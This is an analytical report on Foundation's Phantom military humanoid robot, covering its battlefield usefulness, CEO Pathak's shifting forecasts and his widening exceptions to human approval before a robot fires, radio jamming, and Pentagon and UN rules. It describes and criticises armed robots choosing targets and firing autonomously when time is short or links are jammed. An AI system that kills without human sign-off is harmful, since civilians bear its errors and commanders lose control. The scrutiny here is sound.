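The founders say that a military robot should have a human shape because buildings and weapons are designed for people. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told CNBC that a humanoid might do better than a tracked or four-legged robot in city fighting, which happens among stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors "created for human movement". LeBlanc gave the further example of low bunkers, which flying drones cannot easily enter.

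His argument about weapons is weaker. "How many .50-caliber guns do we have?" he asked TIME, before going on to grenade launchers and humvees. A robot that could use them all, he said, "really unlocks the entire U.S. military". But the army's standard .50-calibre machine gun weighs about 38 kilograms without its tripod, nearly twice the MK-1's stated load, and soldiers normally fire it from a mount. Engineers can put the same mount on a tracked robot, which needs no fingers, and can fit a humvee with remote controls instead of teaching a robot to climb in and drive. Hands make more sense for a robot that has to do several jobs in one trip, such as opening a door, moving a box and then picking up a rifle.

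Ukraine's wheeled and tracked robots already do much of what the founders promise. They carry supplies and the wounded, lay and clear mines, and do engineering work, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). They are smaller and much cheaper than crewed vehicles, and their low profile makes them harder to spot. They do not save much manpower, because each still needs a remote operator, but the operator survives when the robot is destroyed.

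A humanoid lacks that low profile. LeBlanc suggested that Phantom's heat, which resembles a person's, might confuse enemy surveillance. It might, and as a decoy the robot could draw fire away from soldiers. But a robot carrying supplies has to avoid detection, and its upright walk and humanlike heat make it hard to hide from drones that hunt people.

RAND describes serious problems with using ground vehicles as infantry, and Tollast expects them to struggle to hold territory, much as tanks do without soldiers around them. Humanoids would not necessarily do better, because they also run out of power and ammunition and have the added difficulty of moving on two legs.

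According to The Next Web, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that the lesson of Ukraine was to adapt rapidly and build "quickly and cheaply", whereas a human shape is complex and expensive. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects tracked, flying and underwater robots to replace soldiers before humanoids do.

The moral argument counts against Phantom because of its price. One MK-1 costs as much as five to fifteen of Ukraine's robotic ground vehicles. If the duty is to keep soldiers alive, an army should buy whatever saves the most of them for the money, and at present that is almost certainly not a humanoid. The two could still work together, with a tracked vehicle bringing supplies several kilometres to the mouth of a bunker and a humanoid carrying them down the steps. That would be a small but real use for legs, and it is close to what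 Foundation tested.

### If robots fight robots

LeBlanc expects robots to eventually fight each other. He described "droid battles" to TIME, with drones overhead and humanoids walking towards each other. He said war would then become "an economic conflict", which he thought was "all for the better".

Pathak does not seem to have described such battles. He came closest in October 2025, when he told NewsNation that future war would be like "real-life video games" fought by autonomous machines. TIME reported that he imagines swarms of thousands of Phantoms carrying out complex operations, but did not report whom they would be fighting.

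Pathak has been much clearer that he wants both sides to have humanoid robots. "World war is bad," he told TIME, but "a cold war is genuinely a good thing", because it makes everyone innovate quickly. He wanted China, America and everybody else to have the robots, and said that the arms race was "already happening".

This is an odd thing for him to want, because he told CNBC that he hoped to give the US military robots "better than anything China has", and he warned Business Insider that America and its allies needed to be on alert because China was not agonising over military humanoids. Perhaps he wants a close race that America wins narrowly. A race would certainly help him, since he needs better robots to build on Mars. But the Cold War also included the wars in Korea and Vietnam, which killed millions of people, and Pathak had conceded to Koetsier a few months earlier that nuclear rivalry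 pushed fighting into proxy wars. Faster innovation does not justify those deaths, and it has nothing to do with saving soldiers.

A more basic problem is how droid battles would end. A side that has lost all its robots still has its people, its territory and its reasons for fighting, so something has to make it give up. Collin Otis, a co-founder of Scout AI, told TIME that one side's machines would clearly win and the losing nation would surrender, because sending machines against people would be "so catastrophic" that no country would allow it.

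On this account, the threat to human beings ends the war. The robots fight first, and the side whose robots lose surrenders because its people would be next. That could still save many lives if the losers believe the threat and would rather be conquered than resist. Ukraine is a strong counterexample. Its people knew that resistance would be terrible, but they have fought a larger enemy for more than four years, in a war that TIME said had killed some 350,000 people.

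The losing side might also build more robots, which would give its enemy a reason to attack the factories and the power stations that supply them. LeBlanc accepts something like this. He argued that once people had left the battlefield, only attacks on a country's morale would remain, such as Russia's strikes on Ukrainian energy, and that these were at least better than firebombing a population. But such strikes have left Ukrainian civilians without heat in winter, and they can be war crimes. An "economic conflict" of this sort would spare soldiers but move much of the suffering to civilians.

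### When Pathak expects robots at the front

Pathak's forecasts range from about a year to a decade, depending on what he expects the robot to do.

| When he said it | What he expects | When it would happen |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, to NewsNation | Humanoids go into active battlefields before soldiers | Within ten years, so by 2035 |
| April 2026, to Business Insider | Engineers solve the main hardware problems | Within a few years |
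| April 2026, to Business Insider | Humanoids carry out complex missions, such as extracting a target | 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026, to CNBC, as The Next Web reported | Foundation's robots reach the front line with the US military | May to November 2027 |
| July 2026, to Euronews, as Politis reported | Foundation starts testing weapons options | As early as 2027 |

The short forecast and the long one can both be right if the first robots at the front only carry supplies. There is some doubt about the short one, however, because Babel's Ukrainian summary of the same CNBC report says that *testing* with the US military would begin within 12 to 18 months. Testing is a much smaller step than front-line deployment and, given the state of the robot, more believable.

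Pathak's near-term dates have tended to slip. TIME reported in March that the MK-2 was due in April, but in May Foundation was planning to introduce it later in the year. Pathak told CNBC in May that the company would scale up to thousands of robots that year, but by September it had rolled out about ten. His estimate of five to ten years for complex missions is more cautious, and its upper end is fairly close to Brooks's "more than a decade".

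LeBlanc told TIME that humanoid soldiers would "be part of the U.S.'s next conflict" and that such developments could no longer take decades, because America's adversaries would not wait. Earlier weapons did take decades, judging by the magazine's examples. Abraham Lincoln bought ten early rapid-fire guns in 1861, but machine guns did not dominate a battlefield until the First World War, half a century later. Modern armed drones took about 25 years to go from their first mission in Afghanistan to their present role in Ukraine. Humanoids may well develop faster than either, but Phantom still had trouble standing up in early 2026, whereas the drones of 2001 could already fly.

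## Arming the robots and who decides to fire, October 2025 to late 2026

Pathak's general rule is that a human should approve any shot a Phantom fires. Between October 2025 and July 2026 he added exceptions, and the later ones go well beyond anything he first described.

### What Pathak has said about human approval

In October 2025 Pathak told NewsNation that AI would flag targets, plot paths and calculate trajectories, while people would make the final decision to use a weapon. He gave no exceptions to this rule. But he also said in the interview that future forces in the air, on land and at sea "would be autonomous", so he may already have expected the rule to loosen one day. A month later he summed up the rule to Koetsier as "autonomous on how, but not on what".

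In April 2026, Pathak told Business Insider that there was no simple line to draw around autonomy, but that a human needed to "really sign off" before a robot fired a gun. He then made his first exceptions, for anti-drone guns and Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. He said nobody could wait for a human to react when the alternative was "100% certainty of fatality".

His statements up to this point are consistent, because the systems he exempted already exist, shoot at machines and are not humanoids. But in May he told CNBC that robots might sometimes use weapons autonomously because time was short, according to The Public's *Ukraine is already testing humanoid robots on the front line*. In June he told Corbyn that a robot might have to fire by itself to avoid a catastrophic outcome, and that human authorisation mattered less in some scenarios.

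Pathak went furthest in a July interview with the Washington Post, where Duncan (2026), in *Killer robots are on the horizon*, reported that he wants to give armed robots more autonomy over time. Human involvement would taper off when speed mattered, for example when a robot had less than a minute to act and could save lives. Pathak added that nobody makes the world more peaceful by "getting bogged down by arbitrary lines you draw".

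This changes the rule rather than just explaining it more fully. If a robot may shoot a person without approval because time is short, it is autonomous on "what" at the moments when it is most likely to shoot. A more charitable reading is that Pathak was describing the first armed robots to Koetsier and much later ones to Duncan. The May, June and July remarks are also mostly reporters' paraphrases, and his own words may have been more careful. But by July, anyone who had taken the November formula as a promise about armed Phantoms in general could no longer rely on it.

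### Missiles and people

Iron Dome is Pathak's best example, because almost everyone accepts that some defences have to react faster than people can. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's cannon that shoots down incoming missiles, is similar. The crew has only seconds to respond, and a missile carries nobody and is hard to mistake for anything else because of its speed and course. Even so, these systems make fatal mistakes. In 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq mistook a British jet and an American one for missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen.

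A person in a doorway is much harder to identify. In October 2025 Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* raised the question of how accurate such a weapon should have to be, contrasting 90% with 99.9999%. The difference is larger than it sounds. Suppose a robot searches a building that holds 5 fighters and 95 civilians, and shoots everyone it takes for a fighter.

- If it is right about 90% of people, it will shoot four or five of the fighters and nine or ten civilians.
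- If it is right about 99%, it will shoot nearly all the fighters and about one civilian.
- If it is right about 99.9999%, it will shoot one civilian in roughly 10,000 such buildings.

At 90% accuracy, civilians suffer most of the errors because they far outnumber combatants. Air defence has much less of this problem because nearly everything that flies toward a warship at twice the speed of sound is a missile.

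Waiting for approval to fire is also less dangerous when a robot has gone into a building alone, because the army risks only the robot. With Iron Dome, people under the rocket may die during the delay. But if soldiers are close behind the robot or a gunman is about to kill a hostage, an unapproved shot could save lives, and an exception for such cases is defensible in principle.

But "less than a minute" is a generous limit. An operator already watching through the robot's cameras could approve a shot in a few seconds, and many gunfights inside a room end well within a minute. Taken literally, the exception would cover most shots a Phantom might fire indoors. It would be easier to defend if it applied only to someone who was already shooting at people, but Pathak has not limited it that way.

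### When the radio link fails

Human approval also needs a working connection. The robot sends pictures to its operator by radio, and the operator sends permission back. An enemy can jam the link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Walls and earth weaken radio too, so the link is least dependable in basements and stairwells, where a humanoid's legs would be most useful. Some drones in Ukraine avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but a cable that a robot drags through a building can easily catch on a door or snap.

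A robot that loses contact can hold its fire, turn back or choose its own targets. Some Ukrainian drones already assess targets and fire autonomously when Russian jamming makes remote control useless, according to the TIME report in The Independent (Uganda).

If a robot holds fire when its link is jammed, a person stays in charge, but the enemy can make the robot harmless with a jammer. Pathak wants the first robot in to be deadly so that defenders cannot stay hidden, but defenders who can jam it can stay hidden. Jamming would weaken his deterrent force in the same way. Both of Pathak's arguments therefore give an army reason to want robots that can fire without permission, even if he would rather it didn't use them.

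Jennifer Kavanagh, the military analyst who worries that robots make war easier to start, called this "a slippery slope". She told TIME that armies have a very strong incentive to take humans out of the loop, and that neither side in a war can see clearly what the other is doing. An army cannot inspect the software in its enemy's robots to check that they wait for human approval, so it may assume they don't and stop requiring approval for its own. This could happen even if both governments preferred human control.

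### Steps towards an armed Phantom

Foundation began discussing weapons with the government well before it had a robot that could use them. In February 2026 eWeek reported that the company was talking to officials tied to President Trump about a larger military role for its robots, which might include arming them. A Pentagon spokesman told TIME that the department was exploring "militarized humanoid prototypes" to work alongside soldiers, and WIRED reported that the Army funds research towards such robots through a programme called xTechHumanoids.

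In May Foundation released a video of a Phantom loading a mortar, and Duncan noted that the robot moved gingerly. Most infantry mortars fire when the shell is dropped down the tube, so a robot that loads a live one is very close to pulling a trigger. But a person can choose the target and aim the tube first, which makes this a good example of a robot that is autonomous on "how" and not on "what". The robot could not yet do this dependably, given the failed 15-minute attempt that Focal News reported in July.

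Pathak told Corbyn in June that the US military's pilot program covered handling weapons but not firing them. He said the robot's next hands would have wrists to help it fire. In July he told WIRED that Foundation planned to give its humanoids lethal capabilities soon. "We have some kinetic things we're exploring," he said, meaning weapons systems, and he expected to unveil something within a couple of months. But Politis reported that he told Euronews the same month that weapons tests would start in 2027. Perhaps he meant to show a weapon first and test it on the robot afterwards. In November the company launched the MK-2 robot.

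Foundation was also looking for work in the United States, and by March LeBlanc had raised border patrol with the Department of Homeland Security. Gadget Review's *SF Startup Pitches Trump on Militarizing Humanoid Robots* traces the contact to a Washington meeting where LeBlanc discussed robot guards for diplomats and synagogues with Rabbi Yehuda Kaploun, Trump's nominee for antisemitism envoy.

In August Pathak told Fox News that Phantoms could patrol rugged parts of the southern border by themselves (Picasso, 2026, *Humanoid robots could patrol southern border, CEO pitches*). They would look for people and alert federal agents, who would decide what to do, according to Electronics For You's *Humanoid robots proposed to patrol rugged southern border*. "If drones and watchtowers were able to solve for everything," he asked, "why do we still have humans at the border?" One answer is that agents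 also question people, give first aid and make arrests, which the proposed robot would not do.

Pathak said Foundation was starting to negotiate contracts with national security agencies. But a Department of Homeland Security spokesperson said the department had no "non-contractual agreements, pilots, or active prime contracts" with the company, according to a reprint of the Fox article, *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026). Wilkins's (2026) headline, *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*, therefore goes too far. Officials had attended at least one presentation but had not ordered robots.

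A Russian state outlet's summary of the interview, *В США предложили поручить патрулирование границы человекоподобным роботам* (Белкин, 2026), adds that Pathak did not rule out arming the border robots if the government asked. If that is accurate, it is a big step, because most people who cross a border illegally are unarmed civilians, and Pathak's arguments about ambushes and saving soldiers do not apply to them.

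### The 2022 pledge and the reply about China

In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics, published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They argued that putting weapons on robots that can move through homes and workplaces would create new dangers and damage public trust in the whole industry. They did not object to the weapons that governments already had.

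Pathak told Duncan that companies could not keep refusing to arm robots "because no one else shares that", and named China and Russia. He told Corbyn it was dangerous that more firms were not following Foundation's lead. Some companies outside the pledge have moved toward his position. Adam Bry, chief executive of the American drone maker Skydio, said the company had been wrong to suggest that it would stop the military from arming its drones, according to the digital rights group EFF.

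Pathak is right that the Chinese government is interested. *Robot Soldiers In The Making?* (Sruti, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that China had unveiled a military humanoid for reconnaissance, combat engineering and hazardous operations. It is less clear that China is ahead in anything that matters on a battlefield. Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps told Corbyn in June that it was "fanciful" to think China could then fight effectively with humanoids in a war over Taiwan, though he thought this might change in five or ten years. And Unitree, one of China's best-known robot makers, signed the 2022 letter.

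The larger weakness of the reply is that a Chinese robot army might justify building armed American robots, but does not by itself justify letting them fire without human approval. For that, Pathak would have to show that robots that wait for approval would lose to robots that don't. He might be able to, since a few seconds can decide a gunfight and jamming is common. But China could make the same argument about American robots, and both countries would then give up human control because each expected the other to.

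### Responsibility, dignity and reliability

If a robot kills a civilian by mistake, it may be hard to say who is to blame. The commander did not choose the victim, and the programmer may have written the software years earlier. Bonnie Docherty, who teaches at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, told TIME that the legal, ethical and accountability concerns "outweigh any potential benefits".

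Michael Horowitz, a defence official in the Biden administration, thinks critics overlook how much automation armies already use. He told Duncan that the military would use more advanced autonomous weapons only when a commander had decided to use force and had legal clearance. "The last point of human responsibility changes," he said, "but human responsibility never goes away, at least according to Pentagon policy."

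Horowitz's argument works well when the commander can predict what the weapon will do. An officer who switches on a ship's missile defence knows roughly what it will shoot at, but one who sends an armed Phantom into an apartment block knows much less, which makes it harder to blame him for a particular death. War crimes usually require intent or recklessness, so an officer who relied in good faith on a robot that had passed its tests may be formally responsible even though no court could convict him.

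The same is often true when a frightened soldier shoots the wrong person. A robot might leave better evidence, because its cameras record what happened. But investigators can ask a soldier why he fired, and other soldiers learn from seeing him punished. Punishing a robot would achieve nothing, so the pressure to be careful has to fall on the people who build it and send it in.

Peter Asaro's objection about dignity is that robots are "not moral or legal agents", so a person whom a robot chooses to kill dies without anyone having considered whether he should. Clearer blame and better accuracy would not answer this objection. One could reply that artillery shells also kill without judging their targets, and that the gunner may never see the people they kill. Having a humanoid's operator look at each target would arguably show those people more respect than shelling them does, but letting the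 humanoid fire by itself would not.

Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots told Corbyn that the human shape was "extra worrying". As humanoids become common in civilian life, people may find them familiar and trust them, and so misjudge the danger when an armed one approaches. Her concern applies even if a human approves every shot. It also weakens the precision argument, because a civilian who walks up to a robot or fails to obey it may look like a threat.

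Ryan Gariepy's objection is about reliability. He co-founded the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics in 2009, and in 2014 it became the first robot maker to join the international campaign against autonomous weapons. Clearpath also signed the 2022 pledge. Gariepy asks people whether they would let a robot manage all their email. "The technology is not ready yet," he told Duncan. "They fail in unexpected ways." AI agents are improving quickly, and more people may now answer yes, but a mistake with email is easier to put right than a mistake with a weapon.

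Some AI companies share his concern. Anthropic said in spring 2026 that its model Claude was not yet reliable enough for life-and-death decisions, and sought guarantees that the Pentagon would not use it in fully autonomous weapons. The government refused and labeled the company a national security risk. Anthropic's warning is more credible because it went against the company's commercial interest, although its models have improved since.

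Gariepy's concern is that a robot will make a mistake while doing its job, but Pathak has mostly responded to the fear that AI will turn against humanity. He told WIRED that doomsday scenarios about humanoids were "very, very overblown". He also told Euronews that an AI bent on destroying humanity would be far more likely to use drones or nuclear weapons, which is probably true.

### Pentagon policy and the talks in Geneva

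American policy is looser than the rule Pathak gave in 2025. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve an engagement, although TIME wrote that automated systems may engage only with such approval. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

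The directive exempts some defences against fast attacks from this review, provided that a person supervises them and they shoot at objects, not people. Pathak's April exceptions for Iron Dome and anti-drone guns fall within this exemption. A Phantom that could shoot a man in a doorway without approval would need the senior review, but the directive would not forbid it.

Even that hurdle may change, because in July 2026 the Pentagon was rewriting the directive, a month after Trump told officials to take account of how quickly AI was improving. The Senate Armed Services Committee had rejected the strictest limits that Democrats proposed, and its defence bill called on the department to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems while keeping human commanders responsible for the use of force. That wording is close to Horowitz's position and leaves room for the tapering that Pathak described.

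International rules could be stricter. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons but left open whether those rules would be legally binding, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules.

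Earlier in the year, TIME reported that negotiators were considering a ban on weapons that are "inherently unpredictable" or that target people by biometric data, such as their faces. Other autonomous weapons would have limits on where and for how long they could operate, and a switch that let a human stop them at any time. An army could fairly easily confine a Phantom to one building for one hour. Jamming the radio link would disable the stop switch, so that requirement would be harder to meet unless the robot held its fire whenever it lost contact. A robot that meets strangers in unfamiliar rooms may also be inherently unpredictable. The roboticist Robert Griffin told Corbyn that autonomous systems "don't know how to handle open-ended uncertainty yet".

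Pathak told Euronews that he saw no reason to treat humanoids differently from armed drones or ground vehicles. He has a good legal case, since the law depends on who or what chooses the target, not on the weapon's form. Any limits on autonomous drones should therefore apply to Phantom too. The experts in Geneva have two years to write the text, while Pathak hopes to have robots at the front with the US military by the end of 2027.
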